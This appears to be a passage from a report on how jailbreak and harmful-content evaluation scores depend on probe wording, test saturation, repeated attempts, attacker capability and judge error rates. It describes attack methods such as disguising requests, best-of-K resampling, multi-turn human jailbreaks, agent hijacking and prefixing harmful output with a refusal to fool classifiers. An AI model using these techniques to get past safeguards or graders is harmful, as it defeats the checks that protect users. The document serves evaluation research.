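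Golchin and Wetter's conclusion that trigger cues, not harmful intent, largely drive refusals is open to dispute, because their rewording removed the cues and changed the setting together, and they had no condition that changed only one. Some models may have answered because they are lenient about invented settings. A stated purpose is also evidence about the person asking, so a careful human assistant would turn away someone who announced a theft more often than someone whose plans had to be guessed. Deceptive users can exploit a model that behaves the same way, but the model isn't necessarily reacting to vocabulary alone. Golchin and Wetter also ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low where they could, which gave the models less chance to work out an implied purpose.

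OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 supports the general finding. OpenAI writes that training a model to refuse is a strong defence against openly malicious prompts but can be brittle when the user's intent is obscure. For GPT-5, it changed its training to focus on whether the output is safe, and it credits this change for significant gains by GPT-5's fast model over GPT-4o in both illicit-behaviour categories.

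Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so a finding that the free public test sets are poor suits their employer. The affiliation matters little for the similarity counts, which anyone can repeat on the public data. It matters more for the parts that required judgment, such as the choice of judge, the cutoff between grades, and the conclusion that models previously seen as "reasonably safe" all become unsafe. The paper includes its prompts and settings, so another group could rerun the experiment with a different judge, which would be better evidence about the findings than the affiliation is.

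### What blunt probes still measure

Some people ask bluntly. A user who is angry, very young or in distress may not think to disguise a request, and others don't know that wording makes a difference. A low ASR on blunt probes is good evidence that the model refuses requests of this kind, and not every model does. Qwen2.5 7B failed on 21.5% of the original HarmBench prompts and Grok 4 failed on 36%, so a set that is too easy for GPT-4o can still expose problems in other models.

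How far the result carries over to a deployed system depends on how its users word their requests. If a share w of the harmful requests is blunt, then

α = w × α(blunt) + (1 − w) × α(disguised)

With the two AdvBench means as rough values for the two rates, the overall failure rate is about 4.7% if 99% of harmful requests are blunt, about 12% if 90% are, and about 46% if 50% are. Golchin and Wetter give no estimate of w, and it will differ between categories. For example, people looking for insults probably ask more openly than people planning a fraud.

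### Public probes and training data

Publishing a probe can make it easier for models to pass. Researchers copy popular prompts into papers, code repositories and new test sets, and the prompts can then end up in training data. Developers may also train a model specifically to refuse published prompts. A low ASR then shows that the model has learned to handle those prompts, but it may not handle new ones as well.

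Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or four related test sets. StrongREJECT includes 25 AdvBench prompts, so a model trained on either set has already been trained on part of the other. Golchin and Wetter suggest that developers' own training and internal tests rely on cues similar to those in the public sets, since a rewording method based only on those sets worked on every model they tried. This is weak evidence, because the method would also work if disguised requests were harder to recognise.

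A clearer case is the pair of prompt injection tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. OpenAI discloses that it took both tests from data it also used for training, and warns that they do not measure how a model handles new attacks. On the test of attacks through connected services, the pass rate rose from 0.781 for GPT-5.1 to 0.979 for GPT-5.2 and 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Some of that rise may be general robustness, but the test cannot separate it from familiarity with this type of attack.

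OpenAI had dropped these injection tests by the time of GPT-6 Astra because recent models saturated them. Its internal tests now use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that is also used in its adversarial training. Astra scores 99.99% on the GPT-Red test in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated.

### OpenAI's standard set and its harder replacement

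A test set is saturated when nearly every current model passes it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its own standard evaluation of disallowed content as saturated. GPT-5's reasoning model scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, in one personal-data category and slightly above it in another, and OpenAI attributed both differences to chance.

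To measure further progress, OpenAI added Production Benchmarks, a set of multi-turn conversations modelled on real use and designed to be more challenging. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before the GPT-5 card, gives results for the same four models on both sets. Each cell below shows the pass rate on the standard set, then on Production Benchmarks. In the last two rows, the standard figure covers a broader category, because OpenAI combined threatening harassment with hate and extremism, and self-harm instructions with expressions of intent.

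| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, violent | 1.000 / 0.817 | 1.000 / 0.744 | 1.000 / 0.845 | 1.000 / 0.633 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 1.000 / 0.692 | 0.983 / 0.656 | 0.991 / 0.658 | 0.983 / 0.573 |
| Sexual content, minors | 1.000 / 0.967 | 0.971 / 0.866 | 0.990 / 0.862 | 1.000 / 0.939 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.996 / 0.832 | 0.996 / 0.819 | 0.996 / 0.695 | 0.996 / 0.745 |
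| Self-harm instructions | 0.995 / 0.910 | 0.984 / 0.899 | 1.000 / 0.901 | 1.000 / 0.735 |

In the violent illicit category, all four models have a perfect score on the standard set, but their ASRs on the harder set range from 15.5% for o4-mini to 36.7% for GPT-4o. For self-harm, GPT-4o also has a perfect score on the standard set but the worst result of the four on the harder set. In the category for sexual content involving minors, the standard scores differ slightly, but the reported values are consistent with zero, one and three failures in about a hundred probes, so one changed verdict would move a score by about a percentage point.

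The harder set differs from the standard one in length, source and difficulty, so we can't attribute the drop to any one of these from the table. The table does show that a model can have a pass rate of 1.000 on one set of probes and still fail more than a third of another set in the same category.

### Following the harder set through later models

The GPT-5.4 card has results for three successive reasoning models on the Production Benchmarks.

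| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| Hate | 0.841 | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Violence | 0.855 | 0.909 | 0.831 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.837 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 improved significantly on GPT-5.2 in non-violent illicit behaviour and self-harm, and describes the two models as otherwise generally on par. Harassment and violence scores can still improve, but the extremism probes are now as saturated as the old standard set, at least for these models. Scores for non-violent illicit behaviour, the weakest category for all four models in the gpt-oss card, have also reached the top of the scale.

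OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, has a similar table, but it omits harassment and has gore in place of violence. Scores fall as well as rise from one version to the next. For gore, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.812, GPT-5.5 Instant 0.604, its June update 0.827 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.765. GPT-5.5 Instant's score for sexual content rose from 0.836 to 0.989 in one May update. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all its safety evaluations.

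These tables can't be reliably joined into one line from GPT-5 to Astra because the same model gets different scores in different cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.930 for violence, while the GPT-5.4 card gives it 0.855. For threatening hate, o4-mini has 0.795 in the gpt-oss card and 0.724 in the GPT-5 card, published two days later.

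OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. In the August 2026 card, it adds that its policies, graders and datasets also change, and advises against comparing scores directly with those from earlier cards. o4-mini's score moved seven points in two days, which is more than the gap between many of the models in these tables. Readers can compare columns within a card, but a trend across cards mixes changes in the models with changes in the test.

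### Changes in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic made a similar but more tentative change in its 2026 system cards. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, it labels one of its single-prompt evaluations "experimental, higher difficulty". In the example it gives, a medical student makes a harmless request about the symptoms of chemical exposure, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused and Opus 4.6 answered. Tests of harmless requests can also stop distinguishing between models once every model answers the obvious ones.

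Anthropic tested longer conversations with 98 cases in 10 risk areas, running each case 10 times, and found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in any area. The two models may be equally robust, or the cases may be unable to separate them. Anthropic also compared the two models' answers to about 700 ambiguous requests, looking for qualitative differences instead of calculating a rate. One probe in the trafficking category asked how contracts with "new, inexperienced models" could best protect an agency's investment. The wording contains no explicit warning sign. Opus 4.5 questioned the framing, while Opus 4.6 treated it as ordinary business advice. Anthropic judged neither answer overtly harmful, so pass-or-fail scoring might have passed both and missed the difference.

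In July, Anthropic added a multi-turn test suite on election integrity to the Claude Opus 5 card. Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline responses on it than Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept its simpler tests, whereas OpenAI retired its standard set after near-perfect scores. The later Fable 5.1 card reports a similarly near-perfect score of 99.90% on single child-safety prompts.

### Sets built from past failures

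The usual fix for a saturated test set is to collect cases that current models get wrong. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks this way, which partly explains the low scores on them. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.1 card that the conversations are typically very long and that their earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models. The model being tested therefore has to recover from another model's bad answer, which is a different and probably harder task than refusing at the start.

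Selection of this kind also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 harassment probes, with 40 failures in common. They are equally robust on the full list. If an evaluator builds a "hard" set from the 100 probes that A failed, A's ASR on that set is 100% and B's is 40%. If the evaluator builds it from B's failures instead, the two figures are reversed.

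Chance adds to the effect. Models can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, so some of A's failures will have been bad luck. A will usually score better on a second run of the hard set, even though the model hasn't changed.

The bias against older models in Astra's jailbreak tests may also have affected the gpt-oss results. OpenAI found that the two gpt-oss models were generally within one or two points of o4-mini on the standard set and often significantly better on the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI was already running o4-mini when it collected the hard cases. If failures by o4-mini or closely related models helped shape the Production Benchmarks, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the cases.

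Newer models can still score worse despite this bias. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment (0.747 against 0.815) and hate (0.839 against 0.883), and OpenAI acknowledged these as light regressions. Because selection favours the newer model, these drops are more convincing than improvements of the same size would be. An evaluator can reduce the bias by collecting failures from several developers' models and stating how many came from each.

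OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.4 would give ordinary users a harmful reply. It took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 traffic, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy. That is about one violation in 2,100 replies, compared with about one in five on the hard harassment set.

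The two methods also rank the models differently on harassment, hate, sexual content and sexual content involving minors. In these four categories, GPT-5.4 is slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard set and slightly better on representative traffic. OpenAI does not report any of the four differences on the hard set as significant.

The very low violation rate on ordinary traffic is also diluted, because most conversations have nothing to do with harassment. If one conversation in a hundred included a request for harassment, one violation in 2,100 replies would mean that GPT-5.4 complied with about 5% of those requests. If one in a thousand did, GPT-5.4 would have complied with nearly half. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to look for large regressions before a release. Dilution matters less for that comparison, because the two models being compared reply to the same kind of traffic, with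 about the same share of harassment requests.

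## How many attempts were made and how strong the attacker was

OpenAI's estimate of how GPT-5.4 behaves in ordinary traffic counts one new reply per conversation. A person who wants a harmful answer and gets a refusal can ask again, reword the request or work towards it over a longer conversation. A category score therefore depends on how hard the evaluator tries with each probe as well as on the probe itself. Two evaluators could test the same model with the same harassment requests and correctly report scores of 2% and 60% if they put in different amounts of effort.

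### One attempt and many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a compliant answer on the next. Suppose a probe succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

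1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 50 attempts and about 98% in 392. The share of goals met on a single attempt is the one-attempt rate, and the share met at least once in K attempts is the best-of-K rate. Papers call both the "attack success rate".

The formula fails if the evaluator switches off the randomness, because the model then gives much the same answer every time. It also fails if the attacker learns from each refusal, which usually makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

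Probes in a category can differ in how often they succeed, so their average success rate does not determine the best-of-K rate, which is the share of probes that succeed at least once in K attempts. In an invented harassment category of 100 probes, every probe succeeds 2% of the time. In an invented fraud category of the same size, four probes succeed half the time and the other 96 never do. Both categories average 2%, but as K grows, the best-of-K rate approaches 100% for harassment and 4% for fraud.

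| Attempts per probe | Harassment | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 4% |

These are close to the two extremes. For a given average success rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when all the probes are equally likely to succeed. It doesn't rise as K increases when each probe either always succeeds or never does. A one-attempt ASR of 2% is therefore compatible with any best-of-50 rate from 2% to 64%.

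Repetition can also reverse the order of two categories. Suppose the 20% for fraud in the imaginary table came from a fifth of the probes succeeding every time and the rest never succeeding, while every harassment probe had a 2% chance of success on each attempt. Harassment would have the higher rate from the twelfth attempt onwards.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined how the rate grows with K in real jailbreaking data, which covered 159 HarmBench prompts and several leading models. For each individual prompt, the results followed the formula above, and the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with K. Averaged over all the prompts, it fell much more slowly, as a power law:

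−log(ASR at K) ≈ a × K^(−b)

The difference comes from prompts with a tiny chance of success. Once K is large enough that the easier prompts have all succeeded at least once, any further rise in ASR has to come from the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears when the distribution of p has enough weight near zero, with a density that behaves like p^(b−1). The smaller b is, the more prompts sit close to zero and the more slowly ASR climbs. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such concentration of prompts near zero. Every prompt eventually succeeded against it, and its ASR rose faster than any power law.

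An evaluator can use this result to forecast the attack success rate (ASR) at a large K from fewer attempts by estimating how success probabilities are spread across prompts. In simulations where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a curve to the averages. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends reporting that spread instead of a single ASR at a fixed K, and stating the number of attempts per prompt behind any published rate.

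Repetition also affects results in tests of AI agents. NIST, the US standards agency, has studied agent hijacking (prompt injection aimed at AI agents) and suggests that testing several attempts may give more realistic results. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would have raised the rate to 82%. The actual rise was smaller, so some attacks must have been much more likely to work than others.

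### When the number of attempts differs between two scores

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison in the jailbreaking literature that mixed the two kinds of rate. Huang and colleagues had proposed an attack that samples many answers from a model under different settings. They reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for an established attack, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

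Their attack sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per goal, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. The established attack optimised its prompt for 500 steps per goal but sampled only one answer at the end. The 0.89 was therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 came from one attempt per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the established attack's 500 intermediate prompts as well.

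They also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under each setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except under the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. The average barely moved while the chance of success was spread over more prompts, as in the invented harassment category.

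In a further test, they sent Llama 2 7B the 160 plain prompts from Chu and colleagues' jailbreak study and drew 50 answers to each. The best-of-50 success rate was 0.83. With about 50 attempts, the strongest of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 0.88 on the same model, and many of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are roughly comparable at best. Still, if a method does no better than repeating the plain prompt, its result is not evidence that the disguise adds anything.

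The 0.83 success rate is a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is. Some of the "successes" are answers to the harmless questions in the set. The sampling was also unusually random, so ordinary users of a product would probably see a smaller rise from repeated attempts. The result is much better evidence of how the number of attempts affects the measured rate. Chu and colleagues reported 0.31 for the same model and prompts with one attempt per prompt, and repetition accounts for most of the difference.

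### The gap between attacker and target

A weak attacker may achieve less in fifty attempts than a skilled one does in five. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters by having language models attack each other. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers' refusals would not affect the results. Each attacker tried to elicit 50 HarmBench behaviours using automated methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries per behaviour. For each pair, they kept the highest attack success rate that any method achieved.

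They measured general capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The best predictor of success against a given target was the gap between the two:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The ASR follows an S-shaped curve in this gap. For the median across targets, the fitted line is logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62 on the exam. Putting that score into the line gives these predictions:

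| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.90 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |

This matters for any category whose ASR falls from one model generation to the next. Suppose a developer tests each new model with the same automated attacker, and the ASR for fraud drops from 31% to 9%. The curve predicts a fall of that size if the target's exam score rises from 0.62 to 0.80, even if the developer added no new protection against fraud. If the attacker had improved by the same amount, the prediction would still be 31%.

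The drop reflects real protection against attackers of that strength, and many people who misuse a model will be no stronger. It is weak evidence about protection against stronger attackers. An evaluator can keep the old attacker so that results remain comparable across generations, and add the strongest one available to estimate the present risk. Scores for models already in use also go out of date as attackers improve. On the median curve, the attack success rate against a target with an exam score of 0.62 rises from 31% to 68% when attackers' scores reach 0.80.

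Panfilov and colleagues also extend the curve to human red-teamers, treating them as attackers with a fixed score of 0.898. They forecast that people will find fewer successful attacks as models surpass them in capability. The forecast assumes that present methods remain representative, and they acknowledge that four automated methods don't cover everything a person might try. People also learn during a test and reuse a trick that worked on one behaviour against the next.

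Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this came from heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. So developers can make a model's resistance differ from what the curve predicts, and the capability gap explains only part of any red-team score. The published curves also pool all 50 behaviours, so the curve for a single category could be steeper or flatter.

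### Fixed prompts, conversations and human testers

Many category scores come from fixed lists of single prompts, which can't adapt to the target's replies. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared automated single-turn attacks with multi-turn attacks by experienced human testers. It tested four research defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, on 240 HarmBench behaviours. Up to three people worked on each behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each.

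The human testers succeeded on 52% to 88% of the behaviours, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues could run automated attacks on three of the four defences, and six attacks combined succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68% of the behaviours. The fourth defence's developers had reported 0% success under several automated attacks, but the human testers succeeded on 70%. The testers had less success, 52%, against a defence that had looked weaker than the fourth under automated attacks.

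Automated attacks had more trouble than people did eliciting harassment and bullying. An evaluator who relied on automation could therefore have reported that a model was robust in this category when the attacks were weak. This evidence is limited because HarmBench has only 21 behaviours of this kind.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a test of people against machines. The human testers had several turns and a time limit, while the automated attacks had a single turn and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. More than 90% of successful human attacks took more than one turn, so conversation length may explain much of the difference.

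Li and colleagues also ran a separate test on questions about biology with possible weapons uses. The testers had no technical background in the subject and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so the time limit was lifted and the team worked for 240 hours in all. The success rate was 51%, lower than for any of the HarmBench defences, though the rates are not comparable because the targets, questions and grading all differed. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need expertise to draw out highly technical information. A low score in a specialist category may therefore mean that nobody on the red team could recognise a useful answer or steer the model towards one.

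These defences are old and the base model was small. More recent tests of leading models show a similar gap between plain prompts and sustained attack. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on standard safety benchmarks and then against 30 published attack methods, each applied to the same 100 harmful requests. The table gives pass rates.

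| Model | Safe responses on benchmarks | Safe responses under attack | Requests that withstood all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 4% |

Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the benchmarks and second under attack. The benchmarks test social bias as well as responses to harmful requests, so the change in rank has more than one possible cause.

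The last column shows the share of requests that none of the 30 attacks broke, and it looks alarming partly because there were so many attempts. If 30 independent attacks each worked only 9% of the time, just 6% of requests would remain unbroken.

Ma and colleagues also found that fixed-template attacks now have limited success, while attacks that adapt over several turns remain consistently effective. An evaluator who runs the same templates every year will therefore see category scores improve, but the improvement may be weak evidence of how well the models resist an attacker who adapts. NIST likewise advises that evaluations of agents need to be adaptive, because a system that stops known attacks can still have other weaknesses.

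NIST and its partners analysed a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. A test with so many attempts is good at finding failures, but a result of "broken" for all 13 models doesn't show which are more robust.

### Measuring the effort instead of the rate

A model may pass every probe in a set when each is tried only once, but nearly every model fails after enough attempts. The score therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. For this reason, some evaluators decide beforehand what counts as a failure and report how much time or money it took to find one.

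If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. That is 100 attempts for a model with p = 1% and 4,000 for one with p = 0.025%. On 100 probes with one attempt each, the first model would fail about once and the second would almost certainly not fail at all. A reader could attribute the difference between their ASRs, about 1% and 0%, to chance, even though the second model takes 40 times as many attempts to break on average.

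The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the second model as in the first. Across several generations, the time to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours, as Computer Weekly reported. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a count of broken systems would not have shown the improvement.

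The institute limits its claim to certain models and certain categories of harmful request. A model that now takes longer to break for biological misuse hasn't necessarily become harder to break for harassment or fraud.

Search times are also noisy. If experts found jailbreaks at a constant rate and each figure came from a single search, the results for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of five or more about a third of the time, and by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. A 40-fold gap is therefore hard to attribute to luck alone, but a three- or fourfold gap between two single searches would mean little.

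Attacker effort can also be measured in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes an automated toolkit that combines known attack components and sends several hundred thousand prompts to the models under test. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, estimated what an attacker with this toolkit would spend on each model to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

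The cost also varied by domain within a model. For Grok 4.5, it was only $24 in the cyber domain. The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound because the search ended without a success, so it doesn't show which is stronger. All the figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort of their own. FAR.AI reports that expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. It also reports that it tested a representative set of attacks and held some back.

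Average attack times can be misleading if they leave out failed searches. Li and colleagues reported that successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against the defence that testers broke least often and 12.6 minutes against the one they broke most often. These times are close, although testers succeeded on 52% of the behaviours against the first defence and 88% against the second. The averages exclude every attempt that reached the 30-minute limit without success, and the stronger defence had far more of those. Evaluators who publish a time or a cost should therefore also publish how many searches failed and how long each one lasted.

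## Judge errors, blanket refusal and other causes outside the probes

Even with sound probes and a determined attacker, a score can be inaccurate for several reasons, each of which needs its own check. The judge may miss failures. The model may refuse everything near the topic, lack the ability to do the tasks in the probes, or behave more cautiously because it detects a test.

### How judge errors change a score

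Two error rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. If the true rate is the share of responses that really are failures, then

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term comes from the failures that the judge catches, and the second from its false alarms.

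Suppose a model fails on 20% of the harassment probes and 20% of the fraud probes. The judge is a classifier that learned to recognize harassment from abusive comments, so it catches only 6% of the model's civil but frightening letters. It catches 96% of the fraudulent material. Its false positive rate is 1% in both categories.

- Harassment: 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 2%
- Fraud: 0.96 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 20%

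These are the scores in the imaginary table at the start of this report, but here the model is equally weak in both categories. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it averages 89% across the two categories.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For harassment this gives 0.01/0.05, or 20%. But when the judge is poor, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the TPR. If the TPR were 4% instead of 6%, the same ASR would imply a true rate of 33%, and if it were 11%, the true rate would be 10%. Few evaluators have enough labelled failures to tell these TPRs apart, so replacing a judge like this one is better than correcting for it.

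In strong categories, the judge's false alarms distort the ASR more than its misses do. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the expected ASR is 1% even for a perfectly robust model. If the true rate is 0.5%, the expected ASR is about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms.

### Eight judges on the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success* shows how far real judges can differ. The researchers ran an automated jailbreak on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench requests. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses under a written guideline and counted 48 successful attacks, an ASR of 4.6%. Eight automatic judges scored the same responses, and the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model.

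All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, passing 918 and failing 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 labelled failures, so the score depends largely on how those responses are judged.

*What Counts as Attack Success* gives the number of misses and false alarms for four of the judges, from which the error rates follow.

| Judge | Failures caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | TPR | FPR | ASR |
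|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 41 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation, a general content classifier, caught only 13 of the 48 failures, but its ASR was the closest to the human figure of 4.6% because its false alarms happened to offset its misses. An evaluator who chose a judge by comparing ASRs with the human figure would have picked the worst of the four.

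The errors were also concentrated in particular kinds of request. OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. A developer who used it to score a misinformation category would get an ASR close to zero for almost any model. It also reads the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Keyword matching identified 32 of its 34 false alarms on Llama 3 as refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons. Split by category, these results would make Llama 3 look strong on misinformation and weak on weapons, which it had mostly refused to help with. AdvBench's many copies of the bomb request probably made the weapons error larger.

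The HarmBench classifier also missed misinformation, which accounted for 14 of its 16 misses on Llama 3. As a result, the two classifiers ranked the models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 an ASR of 4.4% and Llama 3 an ASR of 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave them 3.5% and 7.7%. By the human labels, the models were about equal, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

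Misinformation is hard to judge partly because people disagree about what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success* separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether the output could cause harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates, which followed the instruction but which nobody would believe. The human guideline counted instructions for weapons or hacking as failures even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible. Another annotator might have made these distinctions differently, and a single annotator can't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. The 23 misses therefore depend on one person's labels, although the classifier's missing category does not.

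The cutoff also matters when a judge gives grades instead of verdicts. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting a 3 or higher as a failure gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Of the 76 papers in the review, 23 did not define harmfulness and 18 left the definition to the judge model, so readers of those papers would struggle to tell what counted as harmful.

### Harmful responses that begin with a refusal

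Some classifiers have learned to treat refusal language as a sign that a response is safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 10,651 of the responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all are labeled "unharmful". A classifier can do well on such data by detecting apologies.

To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a sentence declining the request to each harmful response, leaving the harmful text unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine classifiers. With the sentence at the beginning of the response, WildGuard 7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, switched its verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the responses. Its TPR, the share of harmful responses it caught, fell from 67% to about 30%. Neutral additions, such as a sentence about the capital of France, changed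 the verdict for only 0.7%.

The weakness varied widely between classifiers. Two had been trained on data in which safe responses also included explanations, redirection and offers of other help. Refusal sentences changed their verdicts on about 5% of responses, close to the rate for neutral sentences. Smaller versions of a classifier were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

If the true rate is 20%, and ignoring false alarms, a judge with a TPR of 67% gives an ASR of about 13%, and one with a TPR of 30% gives 6%. If a new version of a model wrote the same harmful letters but began each one with an apology, its measured ASR would therefore fall by more than half. This is the worst case, because the researchers inserted the sentences themselves and did not measure how often models produce such mixtures unprompted. Keyword matching has the same fault because it counts any response that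 contains a refusal phrase as safe. In the review, 14 of the 76 papers used it.

### Publishing a judge's error rates

The garak testing kit offers one model for reporting judge quality. It calls its judges detectors, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page explains how the project tests them on responses with known labels, some from people and some from language models. It publishes three main figures for each detector it has tested:

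- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real failures.
- Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, which is the same as the TPR.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and garak ranks detectors by it.

On garak's scale, an F1 above 0.8 is "excellent" and one of 0.2 or below is "critical". With at least 50 labelled responses, garak also gives a confidence interval, calculated by resampling the data 10,000 times. On the labels in *What Counts as Attack Success*, Llama Guard 3 would have an F1 of 0.80 and OpenAI Moderation 0.25, which is "poor".

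A high F1 does not guarantee an accurate ASR. The documentation includes a sample entry with made-up values: a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.85, which is in the top tier. The same entry gives a "pass recall" of 0.75, so the detector wrongly flags 25% of acceptable responses. If a model really failed on 2% of probes, this detector would report an ASR of about 26%. The F1 is high because about half the labelled responses in the sample are failures, but in a category where the model does well, few responses are failures. A reader who wants to correct an ASR therefore needs the recall and the pass recall, and can ignore the ranking.

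Some detectors have no published score, and according to garak, F1 may mean little for detectors that only search for a fixed string. Such a detector works as designed, so low recall shows that the design misses some failures.

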